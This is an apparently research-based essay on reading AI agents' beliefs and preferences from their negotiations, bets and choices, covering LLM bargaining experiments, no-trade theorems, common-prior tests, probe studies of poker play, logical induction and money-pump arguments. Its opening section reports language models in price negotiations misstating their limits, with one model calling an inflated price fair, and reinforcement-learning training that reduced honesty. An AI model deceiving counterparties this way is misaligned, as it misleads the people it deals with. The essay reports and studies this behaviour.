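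The models' statements about their limits were poor evidence of the actual limits. GPT-5.2 rated the honesty of each informed negotiator from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even at its own expense. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller whose limit was $1.29 asked for $1.95 and called this a fair price. A Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated its lowest price by about $1. The ratings are rough, since GPT-5.2 was one of the five models, but the numerical claims can be checked directly against the assigned limits.

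Anyone who assumed that the models bargained as theory predicts would also have misread the prices. With all five models, the informed side got the smaller share of the gains from trade, although a negotiator who knows both sides' limits should be able to capture most of them. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, an informed seller got 29% of the available gain and an uninformed buyer got 70%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side started from a more extreme price and the informed side conceded towards it.

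Suppose an observer knows that the seller of a bag of rice will accept as little as $1.20 and assumes that the two sides split the gain equally. If the buyer's limit is $2.80, an equal split gives a price of $2.00. With an informed Sonnet seller, however, the price was on average below the midpoint by 21% of the gap between the limits, which here gives about $1.66. The observer would infer that the buyer's limit was 2 × 1.66 − 1.20, or about $2.12. Assuming that the informed side gets more than half of the gain would increase the error, because the same price would then imply an even lower limit.

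Acceptances are better evidence than claims, but they can also mislead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more from bargaining. When they trained only the seller, one training method pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit. Since the price was the midpoint of two offers, the buyer must have been bidding above its own limit. An observer who couldn't see the buyer's instructions would have overestimated how much it valued the goods. Training also lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72 points. In an example from a model trained in both roles, only the prices became more aggressive, while the messages stayed as bland as before training.

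A failed negotiation is weak evidence that no deal was possible. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named a single price. They kept the values and costs the same and changed only what the traders knew. In one condition, each trader knew its own value or cost and how the others ranked. In another, each trader knew every value and cost exactly.

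| Model | Share of possible gains with rankings | Share with exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |

When the models learned exactly what others would pay and accept, they asked for more of the gain from trade. Some buyers bid less than the matching sellers demanded, although both would have profited from a trade. The models' own values had not changed, so the change in prices must reflect what they expected of one another. An observer who inferred values from the prices would have wrongly concluded that the same buyer now valued the same good less.

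Knowing more about the limits affected models differently. Erdogan and colleagues studied two-party bargaining over six messages, scoring an equal split as 1 and no agreement as 0. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 both scored 0.71 when they knew only whether a profitable deal existed. When they knew both sides' limits, GPT-6 Sol's score rose to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell to 0.17. A rule for inferring limits from offers would therefore have to be fitted separately for each model and each level of information.

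Some of these rules could perhaps be fitted outside the laboratory. In December 2025, about seventy Anthropic employees told Claude agents what they wanted to trade and what prices they hoped for, and the agents closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total. Anyone with access to such instructions can compare them with the limits inferred from the offers. This check is less independent if the instructions also specify how to bargain. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), for example, tells its buyer agents never to accept a price above their limit and never to lower an offer. If the agents obey, any price they accept is a valid lower bound on their limit, but this follows from the instructions.

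### A contract that makes exaggeration costly

Negotiators also make claims about the future. Suppose a seller says its ordering software has an 80% chance of meeting a target for reducing the café's waste, while the buyer thinks the chance is 30%. Whatever the seller believes, it wants the buyer to be optimistic, so the claim alone is weak evidence of the seller's belief.

The buyer can propose a contingent contract, one whose payments depend on what happens. It offers a bonus of 10 if the software meets the target, in exchange for 5 off the price. If the seller believes its claim, it expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3, while the buyer expects to gain 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 2. Both should then accept, and their combined expected gain of 5 is the bonus times the difference between their probabilities.

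A seller that cares about expected money and trusts the buyer should accept whenever its degree of belief is above 50%. A refusal therefore suggests that it is below 50%, despite the claim of 80%. But there are at least three other explanations:

- The seller doubts that the buyer will pay. If it thinks the buyer would pay an earned bonus only 60% of the time, the bonus is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.8 to it, which is less than the discount of 5.
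- The seller is risk-averse. If its total wealth, including the original price, is 8, the contract leaves it with 13 or 3. In the family of utility functions used earlier for stakes, a seller with γ = 2 would refuse this even at a probability of 80%.
- The seller is still bargaining. It may want the same bonus for a discount of 4 and expect the buyer to agree.

The buyer can address these separately. It can place the bonus with a third party, which removes the doubt about payment. It can offer a tenth of the bonus for a tenth of the discount, which a risk-averse seller should find much easier to accept. It can also make the offer final, or let a random draw set the discount, as in Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's method. If the seller still refuses, its claim is much harder to believe.

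Acceptance does not confirm the claim either. A seller with a degree of belief of 0.55 who says 80% to get a better price would also accept a discount of 5. A discount of 7.5 for the same bonus is a stricter test, because only a seller with a degree of belief above 0.75 should take it.

The buyer can also offer a choice of contracts. Eliaz and Spiegler (2005), in *Speculative Contracts*, interpret such menus as a way for one party to find out the other's beliefs. Suppose the seller can choose no bonus, a bonus of 10 for a discount of 3, or a bonus of 20 for a discount of 9. If the seller's degree of belief is q, the three contracts are worth 0, 10q − 3 and 20q − 9 to the seller. It should choose no bonus if q is below 0.3, the small bonus if q is between 0.3 and 0.6, and the large one if q is above 0.6. Its choice therefore shows which of these three ranges q is in, under the same assumptions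 about risk, payment and further bargaining.

### What it means when both sides accept a bet

If the seller accepts, the buyer has a reason to reconsider its own 30%, because the seller's willingness to bet is evidence that it knows something about the software. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (1982) showed in *Don't Bet on It* that merely discussing whether a bet is acceptable can reveal enough to make the bet unacceptable. Their result requires the two parties to share a prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had private information.

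Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, give an example that makes the reasoning explicit. Put in terms of the weather, traders A and B consider a bet in which B pays A $1 if it rains and A pays B $1 if it stays dry. A weather map has five possible readings, and each trader can see only roughly which one it is. They agree on these probabilities:

| Reading | This reading and rain | This reading and dry | A can tell it is | B can tell it is |
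|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the reading is 3. A knows that it is 3 or 4, so A's probability of rain is 0.20/0.30, or 2/3. B knows that it is 2 or 3, so B's probability of a dry day is also 2/3. If neither thinks about the other's reasons, both accept. An observer would correctly infer that their beliefs differ.

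But each trader can learn from the other's acceptance:

1. B refuses if the reading is 1, because rain is then very likely. So if A sees "1 or 2" and B accepts, the reading must be 2, which favours a dry day. A should therefore refuse whenever it sees "1 or 2".
2. A refuses if the reading is 5. So if B sees "4 or 5" and A accepts, the reading must be 4, which favours rain. B should therefore refuse whenever it sees "4 or 5".
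3. When A sees "3 or 4", it now knows that B would refuse at 4. If B accepts, the reading is 3, where rain and a dry day are equally likely. B reaches the same conclusion when it sees "2 or 3".

The bet can take place only at reading 3, where it is worth nothing to either trader, so both decline if they are even slightly risk-averse.

Their theorem generalises this to traders who are not risk-seeking, who agree on how to interpret new information and who have no reason to trade before it arrives. If it is common knowledge after the information arrives that all of them are willing to make a trade, each must be indifferent between trading and not trading, so private information alone gives them no reason to trade. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

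A shared prior is the usual way to satisfy the condition about interpretation, but a weaker assumption is enough. Traders may begin with different opinions about rain if they agree on how probable each reading is when it rains and when it doesn't, and if they have already traded on those opinions. The software seller and the café have made no earlier bets, so the theorem rules out their contract only if they share a prior and have no other motive for it, such as insurance.

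A bet between two agents doesn't by itself show that they would disagree if they shared all their evidence. One may be hedging, as the café does when it buys rain contracts, or may not have considered why the other is willing to trade. If an observer can rule out both explanations, the bet is evidence that the agents have different priors. *Disagreement, Information, and Trade* concludes that in zero-sum trade between agents with different priors, who buys and who sells depends on how their priors differ, not on their private information. The buyer of a rain contract is then the trader whose prior favours rain more, who may not be the better informed.

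A refusal is equally ambiguous. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, Morris considers two people with different priors who each have private information. Each will bet on or against an event if the odds are good enough, but will refuse both bets over a range of odds in between. Refusing both does not necessarily mean that either person's belief is vague.

### Testing for a common prior

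An observer who knows the agents' current beliefs can test whether a common prior could have produced them. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, studied when agents without a common prior will trade. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gives a short proof that a common prior exists exactly when no bet exists from which all the agents expect to gain in every possible state of information, a result he credits to Morris and to Yossi Feinberg.

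A bet counts against a common prior only if both traders expect to gain from it at every reading. In the weather example, both expect to gain at reading 3 if they ignore each other's reasons, but A expects to lose at reading 5. The bet therefore doesn't count against a common prior, and the table shows that they have one.

The proof uses the same geometry as de Finetti's theorem. Consider the beliefs an agent would hold after each piece of information it might receive. The priors that fit these beliefs are their weighted averages, which form a solid. A common prior is a point in every agent's solid. If two agents' solids do not meet, a flat surface separates them, and the coefficients of that surface are the payments of a bet that both agents want to make.

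In *Almost Common Priors*, Hellman measures how far two agents are from sharing a prior. For a single event and no private information, this distance is the difference between their probabilities, so it is 0.5 for the software seller and the buyer. The distance limits how much both can expect to gain from one bet. With a bonus of 10, the limit is 2.5 each, which they reach at a discount of 5.5. If each had to pay more than 2.5 in fees, no discount would make a contract with that bonus attractive to both.

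Hellman interprets the result as a Dutch book against the pair. A bookmaker arranges the bet, passes the loser's payment to the winner and keeps both fees, so it profits whatever happens. Each agent's beliefs are coherent, and only the two agents taken together are certain to lose money.

Copies of one language model make good subjects for such tests. They have the same training, so a common prior is plausible, although different roles in their prompts could undermine it. An experimenter could give two copies different documents about the software and offer them a bet, then tell each copy that the other has accepted and offer the bet again. Copies that reason like Milgrom and Stokey's traders should become less willing to bet.

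### Poker and The Chameleon

Negotiators can learn from each other's moves only if they can work out what those moves imply. Card games test this well because the experimenter knows the hidden cards. They also show which actions conceal a belief. A player who raises may be bluffing, but one who pays 10 to see the final cards, with 30 already in the pot, should think it has at least a 25% chance of winning, because no later move depends on what the opponent infers.

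Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama 3.1 70B play two-player poker and asked it 1,084 times what it believed about the opponent's hand. They compared its answers with two calculations, one based only on the visible cards and another that also used the opponent's bets. The answers were slightly closer to the calculation that ignored the bets. The model gave the weakest class of hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. It revised its beliefs after the opponent bet, but the revisions were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones, so they hardly reflected what the bets implied.

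Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for more accurate beliefs inside three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). The models played a three-player version of poker, simple two-action games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, and The Chameleon, in which every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they all vote on who does not know the word. A good clue shows that the player knows the word without giving it away, so players choose clues partly to hide what they know.

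Sobotka and colleagues asked the models about hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and also used probes to read the same facts from the models' activations. The probes were more accurate for four of the five kinds of fact, but the models' own answers were more accurate for the secret word. The researchers attribute this exception to the different method they had to use for words, which compared activations with the model's internal representation of each word. Unlike the other probes, this method was not trained on correct answers, so training may explain some of the probes' advantage on the other facts. A probe can also find information that the model never uses.

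The researchers tested whether the models used these internal representations by shifting activations in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief. In about 70% of trials of the two-action games, this moved the models' choices towards those they made when that belief was true, compared with 50% expected by chance. It had no clear effect on gpt-oss in poker. Writing the belief in the prompt changed the models' actions much more, but neither approach reliably improved their results. The representations are at best weakly belief-like by Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

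Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' beliefs got worse with interaction. The correlation between the changes in a model's internal beliefs and the changes Bayes' theorem required fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of the two-action games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. A long negotiation might therefore give an observer more moves to interpret but less reason to assume that each move reflects everything the model has seen.

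Some choices depended on the order in which the options were listed and had little to do with the opponent. The model often gave the best action according to its internal belief a probability above 0.9 when that action was listed first. When it was listed second, the probability was lower and varied widely. An observer who read each choice as a best reply would attribute false beliefs about the opponent to a model that merely favoured the first option. Reversing the order of the options would reveal this bias.

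The payoffs must also make the best action depend on the belief. In the researchers' example game, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A only 4.2 or 4.4, depending on what the opponent does. B is better in either case, so choosing it reveals nothing about what the model expects the opponent to do, and no belief about the opponent's next move can justify choosing A for that round's points.

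The models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may draw better inferences from an opponent's moves, although results from the hardest of Galanis's markets suggest that they still have trouble. Equilibrium methods assume that agents can draw such inferences. Before using an equilibrium method to infer a model's beliefs, an experimenter can give the model a known hidden value and a known opponent, and check that the method recovers them.

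## When does an inconsistency count against the agent?

A Dutch book or a money pump shows that an agent's prices or choices conflict, but not that the agent is at fault. It may have had too little computing time to see that two questions were related. It may act for several people who disagree, or follow a reasonable rule of choice other than expected utility. It may also be able to stop before the loss occurs. An observer can test each of these explanations after ruling out simpler ones, such as a change in wording or different conclusions reached by separate runs of the same model.

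### When the agent has not had time to think

Coherence requires an agent to respect every logical relation, including those it has not discovered. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since a mathematical truth follows from any statement, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so a coherent agent must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that has not calculated the digit has no reason to be so sure. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the general point that obeying the laws of probability takes computation, so we can't expect estimates made with limited resources to obey them.

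The π example comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which proposes a standard that a limited agent can meet. Each day the agent sets a price for every sentence of a formal language, and a contract on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it may have published every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

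Traders bet against the agent at its own prices. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out its orders for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Each assignment of true or false to the sentences gives the trader a net worth, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider every assignment that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the agent if these net worths never fall below some fixed level but rise without limit. The agent satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can satisfy this criterion.

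Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one contract a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50, and it then gains $0.50 a day forever. A trader can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. If it buys ten contracts on A at $0.20 each and ten on B at $0.30 each, it spends $5. Once the process proves "A or B", the holdings are worth at least $10, even if neither A nor B is ever proved.

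De Finetti's condition applies at each moment, whereas the logical induction criterion applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices. Suppose that on day n the agent gives a probability of 0.55 to the nth digit of π being odd and 0.50 to its being even. It fails de Finetti's test on the first day. The logical induction criterion allows it to make this mistake a thousand times, but not forever, because a trader could make $0.05 a day from it and the total profit would grow without limit. The agent must learn to make such pairs sum to almost 1, even for digits it can't yet calculate, but its prices become fully coherent only in the limit.

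No finite record of trades can violate the criterion, since it permits any finite profit. The theory also gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task needs, as *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* points out, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. An observer can still use the idea by checking whether the arbitrage profit falls as the agent gets more time to reason or more experience with similar questions. A language model with fixed weights and no memory between sessions doesn't learn from its losses, so a trader could repeat the same Dutch book every day. For such a model, limited computation excuses an inconsistency only if the inconsistency is hard to find.

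### Learning to choose well without coherent beliefs

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar idea to choices. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent is boundedly rational if it meets two conditions:

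- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep trying its recommendations, and in these trials the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment x, which varies, and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1 and nothing otherwise. Following the hypothesis "take the payment and expect x" always earns x, so the agent can't go on estimating less than x. If the agent can predict the digits no better than coin tosses, following the hypothesis "take the bet and expect 0.49" earns slightly more than 0.49 on average, so the agent can't go on estimating less than 0.49 either. The same is true of 0.499 and so on. Its estimates must therefore rise to at least the greater of x and 0.50,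 and its rewards must match them. It can earn that much only by taking the bet when x is below 0.50 and the payment when x is above it. Its choices then imply a probability of 0.50, although neither condition involves probabilities.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if one option always guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount. An agent that can always refuse to trade therefore can't go on losing money to a trader. The guarantee doesn't rule out early losses, and the theory treats each decision separately, so it doesn't cover a trade whose loss appears only in a later decision. The researchers leave open whether a modified version would also imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

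In one of their examples, even an agent with unlimited computation cannot both foresee its choice and choose the better option. Option A pays 0.50. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A, and nothing if it chooses B. An agent that knew it would choose A would do better to choose B, and vice versa. A boundedly rational agent learns to take the 0.50.

### How hard is the conflict to find?

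Dragonevskiy grades Dutch books by the number of statements a trader has to combine. At the lowest level, the trader may use only pairs, such as a statement and its negation, or one statement in two question formats. The next level adds trios, such as two statements and their conjunction. A trader needs a trio to exploit the earlier model that gave 0.40 each to rain, snow and a dry day. Selling the model a third of a contract on each outcome gains the trader about 0.07.

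Like the arbitrage profit, the best profit at each level equals a distance to coherence, in this case the largest for any permitted group of statements. This profit never falls as the level rises. For any fixed level, a computer can check all the groups in a reasonable time. Checking complete coherence is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Dragonevskiy concludes that a limited agent can be coherent only up to some level. An observer can therefore report the lowest level at which an agent fails. A failure on simple pairs is much harder to excuse than one that only appears when twenty statements are considered together.

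Dragonevskiy read the probabilities of four small models from the first token of each answer. In the table, the negation columns give the median profit per unit staked, and the last column gives the mean profit from betting on one statement in both formats.

| Model | Negation, Russian questions | Negation, English questions | Same statement in both formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.472 | 0.165 | 0.151 |
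| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.177 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.038 | 0.105 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.052 | 0.117 | 0.070 |

These results are exploratory. The measure Dragonevskiy had chosen beforehand, the median over several kinds of group, was below 0.03 for every model, under the threshold set for abandoning the project. The figure was low partly because the larger Qwen models were almost certain of nearly everything, which makes many groups coherent regardless of the facts.

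The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but when it compared mountains or rivers, the median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48, out of a maximum of 0.50. Its probable ignorance of the facts doesn't explain the incoherence, since a model that knows nothing about two mountains can answer 0.5 to both a statement and its negation. The models had to answer at once, so lack of time to think might explain it. An observer could test this by letting them reason first and seeing whether the profit disappears.

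The grades also led Dragonevskiy to predict that training against pairs would not improve coherence on trios. As predicted, profits from conjunctions stayed about the same. But profits from transitivity, as when A is higher than B and B is higher than C, fell in all ten runs of a later experiment, although they were small to begin with. The grades are therefore a better guide to how hard a conflict is to find than to what a model will learn.

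### When the agent represents people who disagree

Prices may also conflict because they reflect the opinions of different people. In a simple example from Dragonevskiy, half the authors in a model's training data assert some claim and half deny it, and those who assert it write 60% of the formal texts and 40% of the casual ones. A model that predicts text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.60 in a formal context and 0.40 in a casual one. A trader who buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one gains $0.20 per contract, whether or not the claim is true.

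A language model that prices the same claim differently depending on how formally the question is phrased has made no mistake in predicting text, because style is evidence of who is writing. More data would not close the gap. But if the model is supposed to give advice, the two prices conflict, because the formality of a question is no evidence about the claim. An observer can test for this by telling the model that a coin toss decided the phrasing. If the gap remains, the model is still treating style as evidence after being told it was random, which is a fault in an adviser.

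An agent can also be built to act for several people, called its principals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) study what two principals with different beliefs should agree on before the agent starts to act for them. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering the other's, where each principal's expected utility is calculated using their own beliefs.

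In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. For each of them, a whole cake has a utility of 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, each expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

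The theorem describes every efficient policy. The robot starts with weights w₁ and w₂ for its principals. After observing o, it chooses the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a],

where P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal gave to the observation, and E₁[U₁ | o, a] is that principal's expected utility from the action. The policy thus uses each person's own beliefs to judge what is good for that person, and gives more weight over time to whoever predicted better. With equal starting weights of 0.5, a red cake changes Alice's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05:

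| Robot's action | Weighted utility with the starting weights | Weighted utility after a red cake |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 15 | 13.5 |
| Half each | 20 | 10 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 15 | 1.5 |

Critch proves that no fixed pair of weights gives both people 27. An observer who assumes that the robot has one prior and a constant concern for each person therefore cannot explain its behaviour. The robot seems to change its mind about who deserves cake because of a colour that nobody cares about. Critch and Russell show that a single prior fits if it covers an imaginary coin toss that decided both how the world works and whose wishes count. A red cake is then evidence that Alice's wishes count. This is a form of state-dependent utility, and Critch describes the coin toss as a fiction.

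An observer can test the theory by changing what the principals believe. If they agree about the colour, the weights should not change. If Alice is only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, a red cake makes Alice's weight 1.5 times Bob's. The robot should still split the cake, because giving it all to Alice is better only when her weight is more than twice his. A robot that gives her the whole cake is not following the theory's policy.

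However, disagreement between principals doesn't excuse a sure loss to an outsider. Suppose the robot pays an outsider $0.80 for a contract on red for Alice and $0.80 for a contract on green for Bob. Each expects to gain $0.10, but together they pay $1.60 for contracts that return $1. The robot could instead have taken $0.50 from each and given the $1 to whoever was right. That would leave both of them $0.30 better off whatever the colour, so an efficient policy would never accept the outsider's trades.

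The argument also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice thought that Bob had seen the cake, she would want to revise her 90%. An efficient policy also need not be fair, since a policy that serves only Alice can be efficient. A language model trained on many people's ratings may show a similar shift of priorities, but the theorem gives a reason to expect one only if the model's training approximates such an agreement.

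### When the agent follows a different standard

Andrews notes that expected utility may be too narrow a standard because it excludes ambiguity aversion, which some people would want in a system that faces unknown odds. He reports that Tak and colleagues found ambiguity aversion in language models in 2026. To check whether it explains an inconsistency, an observer can apply the finite-data tests for theories that allow ambiguity aversion, then give the agent the missing odds. If the inconsistency then disappears, ambiguity aversion is a plausible cause.

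An agent that judges each ticket by its worst case can still be money-pumped. In Ellsberg's draw, the chance of red is 1/3 and the proportions of black and yellow are unknown. The agent starts with a ticket that pays $1 on red or yellow, which has a worst-case chance of 1/3. It pays a cent to exchange this for a ticket that pays $1 on black or yellow, which has a chance of 2/3. The experimenter then reveals whether the draw is yellow. If it is, both tickets pay the same, and the agent has wasted its cent. If it is not, the worst-case chance is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent pays another cent to get its first ticket back. Either way, it ends up with less money than if it had kept that ticket.

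The agent can avoid the loss without giving up ambiguity aversion. It can look ahead, see that it would later reverse the first exchange, and decline to make it. Or it can make the exchange and resolve not to reverse it. An observer should therefore describe the whole sequence of offers to the agent in advance and see whether it still loses. If the agent loses only when the later offers surprise it, the loss counts less against it.

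The agent's preferences may also be incomplete. Suppose a model is planning the café's Saturday and prefers neither a concert nor a charity breakfast. If it were indifferent, an extra $10 from the concert would make it prefer the concert. If its preferences are incomplete, it can prefer the concert with the extra $10 to the concert without it, and still not prefer either version of the concert to the breakfast. Offering a small improvement to one option is a good way to tell incomplete preferences from indifference.

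### Can the agent avoid the money pump?

A trader may be able to exploit this gap. Suppose the model has planned the concert with the extra $10. The trader offers the breakfast instead, and the model may accept, since it doesn't prefer its current plan. The trader then offers the concert without the $10, and the model may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it has given up $10 for nothing. Arguments of this kind use an agent's vulnerability to such trades to support the axioms of rational choice. Andrews cites Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book as a recent treatment of them.

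The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that agents can avoid such losses without satisfying the axioms. The model could follow the rule of never accepting an option worse than one it has already given up. It would then refuse the worse concert after exchanging the better one for the breakfast. It would lose nothing and still have no preference between concerts and breakfasts.

The rule works better for incomplete preferences than for circular ones. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, exchanges it for C and is then offered B, which it prefers to C. Under the rule, it must refuse B because B is worse than A, even though it prefers B to what it has. An agent with incomplete preferences never faces this problem if the preferences it does have are transitive.

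Defenders of money-pump arguments can reply that the past should not matter. Two models that both hold the breakfast and face the same future offers can reach the same outcomes, so it seems odd that one should refuse the worse concert only because it once held the better one. Thornley's side can answer that the history is a reason to refuse, since accepting would complete a series of trades that is worse than making none. This answer seems good enough for an agent that remembers its trades. But a language model can't follow the rule across sessions that share no memory, so an observer should run the exchanges both in one conversation and in separate ones.

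Another reply is that the rule makes the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. After exchanging the better concert for the breakfast, the agent acts as though the breakfast were better than the worse concert. But this apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers. A copy that starts with the breakfast and gives it up for a concert will refuse a slightly worse breakfast. It might accept a slightly worse concert, but only if it had never held a better one. Running copies through different orders can therefore reveal that the preferences are incomplete, even if no single copy loses money.

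An agent can escape a Dutch book in a similar way. For example, the model that priced rain at $0.55 and a dry day at $0.50 could buy the first contract and then refuse the second. Most tests on language models involve no actual bets, so the profit measures the conflict between the answers and doesn't predict a loss. This escape defends inconsistent prices less well than it defends incomplete preferences. The agent has still valued the two contracts at $1.05 when together they are certain to pay $1, whereas having no preference between a concert and a breakfast involves no contradiction.

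Andrews cites 2025 work by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as disputing that rational choice theory is an appropriate foundation for the behaviour of language models. They would rather judge an AI system by standards that suit its social role. An assistant that helps one couple plan a cheap wedding and another plan a lavish one has no single preference about weddings, and its role doesn't require one. But some roles, such as forecasting, do require coherence. If a forecaster gives a 55% chance of rain and a 50% chance of a dry day, a café that orders umbrellas based on the first figure and ice cream based on the second will tend to order too much, even if the forecaster avoids bets.
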